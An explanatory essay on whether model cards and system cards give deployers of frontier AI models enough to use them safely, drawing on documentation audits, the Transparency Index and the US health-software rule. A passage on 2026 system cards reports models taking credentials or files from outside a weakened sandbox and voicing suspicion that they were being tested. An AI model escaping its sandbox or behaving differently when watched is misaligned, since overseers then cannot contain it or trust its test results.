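# Whether documentation alone lets deployers run frontier AI models safely

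## What a deployer receives and what it has to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A single model can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. A few companies train these models, and far more organisations use them, including banks, hospitals, schools and public authorities. These organisations seldom have contact with the people who trained the model. They receive a way to run it and documents about it, and it is an open question whether the documents are enough for safe use.

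A developer is an organisation that trains a model and releases it or offers it as a service. A deployer is an organisation that uses another organisation's model, which can be hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on the machines of its developer or of a cloud company, and the deployer sends it text over the internet and gets text back. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most "open" models are open only in this sense, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.

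Many of the strongest models are available only as hosted services. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for system administrators, lists eight releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba within ten days, none of which a deployer can download. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, add protections, change it or retire it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warns that after release, determined attackers could train the models further to remove their refusals, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access. The larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs as little as 16 gigabytes, so a deployer can run either without a data centre.

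### From model cards to system cards

The best-known document that comes with a model is the model card, which was originally meant to be one to two pages long. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish one with every trained model. They argued that people who wanted to use a model had no way to see its systematic errors beforehand. Commercial face analysis systems, for example, had worked worse for darker-skinned women, and such errors had come to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected spoke up.

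The proposed card has nine sections, which cover the model's maker and version, its intended purpose, the conditions that may change its performance, the measures chosen to judge it, the test data, the training data, the results, the ethical questions it raises, and any remaining warnings and advice. The card centres on test results broken down by group and by condition, such as age, skin type or lighting, so that a reader can see for whom the model works badly. In a sample card for a smile detector, the model wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than it does other groups. The same card rules out using the detector to judge emotions.

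Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader, from machine learning practitioners to the people whom a model affects, and organisations deciding whether to adopt a model were among them. (*["Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024]* is a later discussion.)

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) discusses the concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which introduced the format, does not claim that a card is sufficient. It says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

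A model card describes one model, and most products contain more than that. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which can be used in one system to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed, and the company hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that organisations that build a model into their own systems need more than a model card, because much of the risk depends on the system around the model.

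OpenAI used the name "system card" for something closer to a safety report. Its card for GPT-4, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covers the model together with usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI said it wrote the card to encourage further work on safety measurement, mitigation and assurance, a goal more relevant to researchers than to deployers. It called the card "not comprehensive" and did not cover custom fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples).

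By 2026 system cards had grown very long. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 runs to 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 opens with tests under the company's own risk policy, including whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The results bear on whether Anthropic should release the model, which is a separate decision from whether an organisation should use it for a particular job. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the major system cards, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of what the cards contain has to be there in case something goes wrong.

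The cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and its change log had six entries by the end of the month. One corrects the model's scores on a health benchmark, which OpenAI had misconfigured. A hospital that read the card only on the first day would still have the wrong scores.

The two names mean different things, though developers do not always distinguish them. OpenAI called the gpt-oss document a model card because other organisations would build the systems around those models and make their own safety decisions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos illustrate the difference. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A description of the model alone would therefore not distinguish the two products.

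Along with its card, a hosted model usually comes with a usage policy and technical documentation for programmers. An open-weight model comes with a licence and sometimes an acceptable use policy, although Chae and colleagues found such a policy for only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In their account, the card provides information, the policy sets out which uses are acceptable, and the licence creates legal rights and duties.

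### The deployer's tasks

A hypothetical deployer, a regional benefits office, wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions about eligibility, deadlines and the papers they have to send in. It expects 10,000 conversations a month and has two engineers but no evaluation staff. It can use either a hosted model or an open-weight model that it would run itself. The office must choose a model, configure it, add safeguards, test the result, monitor it in service, and respond to failures, in that order.

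Published scores help somewhat with the choice. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's hosted model scored 59 on a general index of ability and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, but Google's model costs about 13 times as much per task. Google's model also led a test of factual recall, though it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The office also has to consider things that no score measures, such as whether claimants' messages are allowed to leave its own machines and whether two engineers can keep a model server running.

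Configuration means everything the office sets around the weights: the written instructions, the sampling settings (which control how much the wording varies), the number precision, the tools, the data sources and the serving software. These choices can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model scored 37.1% on a mathematics competition at its low reasoning setting and 91.7% at its high one. OpenAI calls it "critical" to use the chat format the models were trained on, and tells deployers to remove the model's earlier reasoning from long conversations. A hosted service makes some of these decisions for the deployer.

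Safeguards are protections around the model, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, access limits and human review. A hosted model comes with some of them in place. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers and monitors all use in which the model operates tools. But OpenAI expects that some deployers of gpt-oss will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. Whichever model the office picks, it has to decide when the chatbot should hand a claimant over to a caseworker, because no developer can decide that for it.

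The next step is local evaluation, which means testing the model on the office's own data, users and configuration. Mitchell and colleagues advised writers of model cards to use one set of test cases that matches the expected users and another that is deliberately harder, and the same advice works here. The office could draw the first set from past enquiries, and the second could include unusual households and people writing in a second language.

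The office has to monitor the chatbot from the first time a claimant uses it, because benefit rules change, users ask things nobody foresaw, and the provider of a hosted model may update or retire it. When something goes wrong, the office has to correct the advice, find the claimants who relied on it, and perhaps switch the chatbot off. It may also need the developer to repair the model. The provider of a hosted model can do that for every customer at once, but an office that runs an open-weight model has to install a corrected version, if there is one, or work around the fault.

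### When documents would be enough

A deployer can run a model safely without preventing every failure, as long as it keeps harmful failures below a level suited to the use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level, and the same idea works for a single deployer. At 10,000 conversations a month, an error rate of one in a thousand would give ten claimants a seriously wrong answer each month. The office might tolerate that rate for mistakes about opening hours, but it should not tolerate it for telling eligible people that they have no claim.

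Harm can be accidental, as when the chatbot gives a wrong deadline or an automated system takes an action nobody authorised, or deliberate, as when someone tricks the chatbot into revealing another claimant's file. The distinction matters for testing because an attacker can keep trying. If a trick fails 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An average failure rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbot resists attack. The office also cannot prevent some misuse, since a criminal can download an open-weight model instead of using the office's chatbot.

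The question, then, is whether a deployer that has only the documents, and no help from people who know the model, can keep both kinds of failure in its own service below a suitable level. It can do so only if four conditions hold:

1. The information it needs is in the documents.
2. The deployer reads and understands that information.
3. The information remains true in the deployer's configuration.
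4. The deployer can act on it.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Documentation doesn't help an office that never reads it, and even careful reading is of little use if the test results no longer apply because the office has added its own instructions and data. If one condition fails, something else has to compensate, such as local evaluation, expert support or a narrower use of the model. The conditions are more demanding for some uses than others. An office that wants a model only to draft internal memos, which staff then check, needs to know much less than one that lets it advise the public.

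The fourth condition is easiest to meet when the advice is to avoid a particular use. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss models are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease, and the benefits office can follow that without any engineers. Advice to add safeguards is much harder to follow. Somebody has to select a filter, set its threshold, find out how many legitimate questions it blocks, and adjust it if it blocks too many. The office has two engineers, who also have all their other work to do.

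## What the documents say and leave out

Most research on whether documentation contains the information deployers need covers open-weight models, because a program can collect and compare thousands of their model cards on Hugging Face. Hosted models have far fewer documents, and much of the systematic evidence about those documents comes from a yearly index that scores companies rather than individual cards.

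### Audits of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had one, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used a keyword search to identify which sections each developer had filled in. The data predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

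| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. Model cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, but more than half had no evaluation section.

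Even a completed section might not help a deployer much. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Across all cards, only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall score for a test set, which can hide the errors for particular groups that Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to expose.

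Some sections contain only placeholder text, because several software tools generate a card automatically and leave phrases like "More information needed" under the headings. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper, removed this text before counting. Of the 456,545 models they studied that were ready for use in June 2024, about 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% had documentation of risks or limitations. The 2.2% figure is far below the 17.4% in the table partly because it covers models with no card. But the researchers also made a like-for-like comparison, and still found much less risk documentation than the earlier audit had.

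These low rates are weak evidence about the models that a public office would consider, because individuals had contributed about 88% of the projects and only about 5% had gone into any application. A more useful result, from a sample of 7,092 models, is that the odds that a card covered risks were about 2.5 times as high if the developer had also reported an evaluation, after adjusting for features such as model size and team size. Cards for medical and financial models were no more likely than others to cover risks.

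Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at 789 of these models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six tests. Models with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks, with 53% lower odds for each increase of one standard deviation in the score. A deployer that picks a model from the top of such a ranking may therefore get less information about its faults. But only 8.7% of the 789 models, about 69, had documented risks, so the estimate rests on few cases.

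The audit by Chae and colleagues is more recent and closer to what deployers use, since it covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Popularity did not predict how many governance-related keywords a card contained, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01). Liang and colleagues had found fuller cards for popular models, but they compared the top 100 with the whole site, whereas Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. Within that group the developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

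Counting keywords is a rough method. Chae and colleagues searched for terms linked to twelve kinds of risk from a framework by the US standards agency NIST, and some of those terms are everyday words. For example, "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card that mentions the model's "capabilities in translation" would count towards both. This probably helps explain why these were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models, ahead of harmful bias with 183.

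The method is better at showing that safety information is missing than that it is present. A card that contains none of the words almost certainly has no safety results, though the developer may have put them in a separate technical report. But the words can also appear in a copied standard warning or a passage about something else, so the share of cards with safety information that a deployer could use is probably well below 75.2%.

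### Turning a warning into a usable statement

Chae and colleagues also criticise many safety sections for relying on broad disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying what the developer tested, which failures it saw or what made them more likely. They call these claims "non-operational" because a reader can neither check them nor use them to assess a risk.

Suppose the benefits office finds this warning in a card: "The model may give inaccurate information." This is true of every language model, so it gives the office no reason to do anything differently. A usable version might read as follows, with invented figures:

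> In May 2026 we asked the model 1,000 questions about benefit deadlines in English and 1,000 in Spanish, without supplying the rules. Two caseworkers checked the answers. The model gave a wrong deadline in 4% of the English answers and 11% of the Spanish ones. When users disputed a correct answer three times, the model abandoned it in 15% of conversations. We did not test other languages, or answers based on documents supplied by the deployer.

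From this, the office can estimate that if it receives 500 questions in Spanish about deadlines each month, the chatbot will answer about 55 of them wrong, and it can send all such questions to a caseworker instead. The office also knows that the developer did not test the setup it is most likely to use, in which the chatbot looks up the rules, so its two engineers can start their own tests there.

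The card that Chae and colleagues propose gives "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as an example entry. The percentage alone doesn't show how precise the estimate is. If the developer tried 20 requests and the model refused 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 2,000 requests, the range would be about 94% to 96%. The card therefore also lists the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers.

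### The Transparency Index and undisclosed test settings

Evidence on hosted models comes mainly from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

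The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. For instance, a company could no longer earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities and had to list the ones it had specifically trained for.

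The companies changed as well. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the four newcomers scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, which pulled the average down. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Some information did disappear, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet, as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, still presents the 2025 results. It advises caution about the fall.

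Much of the Index covers information that deployers don't need, such as training costs or the company's organisation chart. Companies scored worst on disclosing what went into their models, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. They did better on the model and its release (13.8 out of 30) and on its use afterwards (17.8 out of 36). These last two groups include change logs, guidance on responsible use and recommended protections against attacks, all of which the benefits office would want. The overall average therefore somewhat understates how useful the documents are to deployers.

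Scores vary widely between companies. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make many of the most widely used models, averaged 36.

A more serious problem for deployers is missing detail about the tests. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish plenty of results but often too little information for anyone else to repeat the tests. To earn the point for a repeatable test, a company had to publish its code and prompts. Settings also matter a great deal, because either of the smaller gpt-oss model's two scores on the mathematics competition would mislead a deployer that did not know which reasoning setting OpenAI had used.

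None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers. Without knowing the overlap, a deployer cannot tell how much of a high score reflects ability that would carry over to its own users' questions.

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to choose settings that make the model look good. But according to Wan and colleagues, only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and it is often unclear how independent the paid testers are. Outside evidence can also give readers grounds to dispute a developer's conclusions. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI. Mowshowitz objects, citing an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.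 The estimate came from METR, which evaluates frontier models. That figure is of little use to the benefits office, which would gain more from an outside test of how often each model makes ordinary mistakes.

### What a deployer can use in a 2026 system card

System cards contain far more evidence than the average model card, but the parts that matter for a particular use are hard to find. Two cards that Anthropic published in autumn 2026 illustrate this. One covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. The other covers their successors, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is the version for general use.

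The clearest practical information is about blocked requests. Anthropic warns in the summary of the 5.1 card that Fable's classifiers, the programs that screen requests, will block some harmless cybersecurity work. They do this less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. A software company that wants help with security work could choose Opus 5 for that reason, or plan for interruptions. But Anthropic gives no rates with this comparison, so the company would not know how many blocked requests to expect.

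Anthropic's figures for the next version have the same weakness. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests on its own products. If the older model blocked 200 of a deployer's 10,000 requests, the new one might block 90, but if the older model blocked only two, the change would hardly matter. The percentage also does not separate harmless requests from those Anthropic intended to block.

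Perhaps more importantly, the same report states that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers. A deployer in either field that tests only Fable's own answers would miss some of the answers its users will see.

Some of the safety results are specific enough to use. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. It had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. A deployer that lets a model operate other programs has good reason to avoid the older versions, and to keep passwords out of the model's reach whichever version it uses.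 But both new models said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Useful findings can also appear in unexpected chapters. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the 5.2 card's chapter on biological threats, Anthropic reports that the model cites literature that is only superficially relevant and overestimates the novelty of small variations on existing work. Any university that wants to use the model for literature reviews should know this, but its staff might reasonably skip that chapter.

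The overall verdicts are harder to use. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The change is candid, but the benefits office could not use it to set a filter or rewrite an instruction. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the biology results for 5.2, asking what kind of higher number would have crossed the company's next threshold.

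The corrected health scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra are closer to what a hospital needs. Comparable results for several models are rarer still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of frontier models seldom report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness and privacy over time does not exist. If the benefits office wanted to know which of two models treats claimants more evenly, it would probably have to test them itself. Even an excellent card would leave some testing to the office, because no developer could be expected to test a model on one region's benefit rules.

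### Proposed remedies and their costs

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models. The card prioritizes a model's origins because developers often train models on text generated by other models and seldom disclose this consistently. A model's refusal behavior may come from another company's product, and a deployer that knew this could check for that product's known faults.

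For the benefits office, the section on observed behaviour would be more useful. The developer would record how the model responds to direct harmful requests, to the same requests reworded or framed as role-play, and to pressure that builds over several messages. The form also has space for specific known failures and for anything the developer did not test. But other parts are only boxes to tick, including one for resisting role-play attacks, and safety benchmark scores are optional. A developer could complete much of the form without giving any numbers, and the result would be nearly as vague as the disclaimers that Chae and colleagues criticise.

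Standard scoring would put more pressure on developers to give numbers. Chae and colleagues suggest shared test procedures and public rankings that include safety. Chakraborti and colleagues also want rankings to measure more than performance, which makes sense because the high scorers in their sample documented fewer risks. The Transparency Index already applies one such standard by requiring published code and prompts. But later models may train on the published questions, so developers would need to keep some private and let an outside tester run them.

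Developers write their own model cards and have an incentive to make their models look good. Chae and colleagues accept this objection but reply that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card has to be consistent with the usage policy and the licence. That reply is weak for test results, because all three documents can be consistent and still omit the same failure. Their other suggestions, outside audits and checks by the sites that host models, address the problem more directly.

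Another objection is the time and staff required. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee took only about 40 minutes on average to write a detailed card of roughly 600 words for an existing model. Testing takes far longer, and Chakraborti and colleagues point out that guidelines often divide the work among developers, social scientists and managers, which is unrealistic for someone working alone. The objection has much less force for the large companies behind frontier models, which already run extensive tests but often don't publish the settings and error rates.

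Longer documents are also harder for readers to use. Chae and colleagues cite research finding that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They respond that model cards are for technically capable organisations rather than ordinary consumers, and that a template should not overload them. This response is more convincing for a software company than for the benefits office, whose two engineers might have to find a few relevant lines in a card as long as the one for Claude Opus 4.8.

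## Whether deployers read and use documentation

Even a specific warning makes a service safer only if somebody at the deployer reads, understands and acts on it. Researchers have mostly studied the first two steps, usually by showing sample documents to a small group and asking for opinions.

### Studies of readers

Hugging Face's 2022 *User Studies* had only eight respondents, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. When asked which parts of a model card they would look at first, they ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second. But their ranking closely followed the order in which the survey listed the sections, so it is weak evidence of how they read in practice. Hugging Face did not observe any of them choosing or setting up a model.

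The respondents found an ordinary card concise and readable, but most found an interactive one overwhelming. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues were more hopeful about interactive cards, which they designed for analysts without AI training. They collected 30 people's reactions to standard and interactive versions. According to Yoo, Stroud and colleagues in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), one lesson of that study was that designers have to consider the organisation in which people will read the card as well as the card itself.

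The most detailed evidence on whether readers understand documentation comes from hospitals. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They showed each participant three descriptions of the same prediction model: a model card, a "Model Facts" label designed for clinicians, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for academic papers.

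The clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. The TRIPOD-AI version had a relevant passage on "class imbalance" (far more cases of one kind than another in a dataset), but they found the wording too technical. They also struggled with the area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. Participants thought the warnings were too vague and easy to miss, and considered none of the three formats sufficient alone. They preferred a short summary, with optional detail, inside the software that clinicians already use.

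Most clinicians probably know less about AI than these eight, who all worked in academic or specialist hospitals and had come across AI tools before. They may also have been unusually willing to read. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, and 18 did not take part. Eight of the 18 said they had no time, and ten gave no reason.

Yoo and colleagues showed mock-up labels for two heart-related tools to 18 cardiology patients. The patients wanted more detail about the technology, but they also relied on outside signs of quality, such as a regulator's approval. Patients are not deployers, but a small office may well read a model card in the same way, looking for a sign that a competent person has already checked the model.

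There is much less evidence about what people do after reading documentation. Karen Boyd made one of the few direct comparisons in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 participants a task using a dataset with deliberate ethical problems. Eleven of them also got a datasheet, which is similar to a model card but describes a dataset. They opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but few deployers work on a single task while thinking aloud to a researcher.

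Documentation may also affect which model people choose. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. But a fuller page might simply look more trustworthy, and download counts don't show how anyone configured the model.

Mingels and colleagues describe a case in which a tool's stated purpose did not prevent misuse. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. Another research team used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate. The team either did not know the tool's purpose or disregarded it.

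None of these studies measured whether documentation led to fewer harmful failures in a working service, and no experiment seems to have done so.

### The US rule on health software

The United States has required this kind of documentation for health software, and the government has since concluded that hardly anyone used it. The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid reductions in some Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had certified software, according to survey data that ONC relied on, cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

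In December 2023, ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which required vendors of certified software to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they included. The attributes included the tool's intended use, intended patients, known risks, training data and external validation process. ONC called these "model card" requirements. Vendors also had to let users view and change the attributes, and had to follow certain practices for managing a tool's risks. They had until the end of 2024 to comply.

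Many of these tools are much simpler than a frontier AI model. One example, from a letter by the California Department of Justice (2026), predicted which patients would miss appointments so that a clinic could double-book those slots. But like the benefits office, a hospital that buys such a tool depends on documents about something it did not build.

On 29 December 2025, after less than a year of experience with the attributes, ONC proposed to abolish them. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revised seven.

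ONC gave four reasons for dropping the attributes, and the California Department of Justice quotes and answers each one. First, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. Second, it knew of no published research showing that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. Third, vendors had complained that other companies selling similar tools did not have to comply. Fourth, ONC expected that a lighter burden would encourage innovation.

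The first two reasons are based largely on a lack of evidence. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked ONC what literature review or evaluation it had done and how it had monitored whether the requirements worked.

ONC had much better data on some other requirements, including one for software that reconciles a patient's records from different sources. It reported that customers of Epic, a large vendor, had used this feature to reconcile 66 million medications in 2024. ONC proposed to remove that requirement too, arguing that the feature was so well established that vendors would keep it anyway. The proposal's declared aim was to deregulate, and ONC treated both the heavy use of this feature and the apparent non-use of the other as reasons to do so.

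The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association, whose members would have been the main readers of the attributes, asked ONC to keep them.

In his department's letter, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opposed the change, citing an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office opened in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built the models, and said vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Bonta argued that if some providers find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. He added that federal law requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and that this would be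 much harder without the attributes.

Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. People who join such a coalition probably care about transparency more than most, and those who call information important may not use it. His letter contains no example of a hospital that rejected or reconfigured a tool because of a source attribute.

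In another of his examples, a widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs tended to be lower, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A vendor's card could disclose in one line that the tool predicts costs, which might help, but the reader would still have to work out why that was a problem.

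ONC announced the final rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the rule will save an estimated $1.5 billion in compliance costs and that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans. ONC removed 14 requirements instead of 34, but it still abolished all the source attributes and the risk management duties, effective 28 December 2026.

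National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with the attributes. Developers were well placed to notice this, but they also bore the cost of the requirements and so stood to gain from their removal. The decision may not be permanent. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules.

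### What low use can show

If ONC is right that very few clinicians ever opened the attributes, the information may be useless. But the attributes may also have been badly designed or too new, or ONC may have had the wrong readers in mind.

AMIA makes the last of these points, arguing that the attributes mainly help the committees that decide whether a health system should adopt a tool, and that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. It says health systems already ask vendors for model cards when they consider buying AI, and can use the cards to write guidance for staff. If a committee of five reads a card on behalf of a hospital with 2,000 clinicians, a survey of those clinicians would find almost no use, even if the committee had used it to reject a dangerous tool. ONC did mention administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so its claim covers some of these readers. But the lack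 of public evidence about them is unsurprising, since hospitals have little reason to publish the minutes of purchasing meetings.

The timing also makes low use hard to interpret. ONC proposed to remove the attributes only 363 days after the deadline for supplying them. A hospital that had installed its tools before 2025 might have made no purchasing decisions in that time, and researchers had little time to study the effects and publish. AMIA called the removal premature for this reason, and pointed out that vendors had already paid most of the cost of complying.

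There is some indirect evidence that the American attributes were badly designed. The Dutch clinicians wanted some of the same facts, such as whom the training data covered, but could not easily use them in the technical form they saw. If American clinicians had the same difficulty, a shorter summary might have worked better.

The US health department, of which ONC is part, chose to redesign another disclosure that was little used. In October 2026 it concluded that consumers could not easily find or use the prices that health insurers have to publish. According to Mondaq's *Departments Finalize Transparency In Coverage Rules* (2026), it responded by requiring a single file format, plain-language descriptions and a senior official to vouch for the data. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said when announcing the change that publishing huge amounts of data does not necessarily produce useful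 information. Three weeks later ONC abolished the source attributes. Prices are easier to standardise than facts about AI models, but low use did not force the department to abolish the attributes.

None of this shows that the attributes worked. AMIA, which wanted to keep them, accepted that there was too little evidence to judge their effectiveness. Settling the question would require records of whether hospitals read the attributes when buying a tool, then tested it on local patients, and whether they turned any tools down. Comparing hospitals that had the attributes with similar hospitals that did not would be better still. ONC's evidence supports only the conclusion that few clinicians used the attributes in their first year. That is a reason not to count on clinicians to catch a tool's faults by reading about them, but it is weak evidence that the information had no value to anyone.

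### The case against mandated disclosure

ONC's experience fits an older argument about disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring one party to inform another usually fail, whether the subject is mortgages, medical consent or privacy. Such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, the discloser presents it well, and the recipient reads it, understands it and uses it to make a better decision. They think all of this seldom happens, and that better drafting won't solve the problem.

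Disclosures can fail because there is too much to read. A single disclosure can contain more than anyone can absorb, and even a short one competes for attention with the others a person receives. Many readers also lack the background to interpret the facts and would rather not study a subject they will need only once. When a disclosure fails, legislators tend to require a longer one, because adding information appears to cost little and few people object to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that people mostly want advice from someone who understands the subject rather than the data itself.

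Much of this applies to AI models. A deployer may have several long system cards to compare, and the usual remedy for an uninformative card is to add more fields. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, adding fields could make the problem worse, and EU law would share the problem because it also relies partly on documentation.

Chae and colleagues reply, with good reason, that organisations are more capable readers than consumers. A consumer reads a mortgage disclosure in her own time, for one loan, whereas an organisation can pay someone to read a card, and everyone who uses the service benefits from that person's work. Organisations also make similar decisions repeatedly, so they can learn what to look for. Boyd's participants, who had relevant skills and a reason to look, opened the datasheet.

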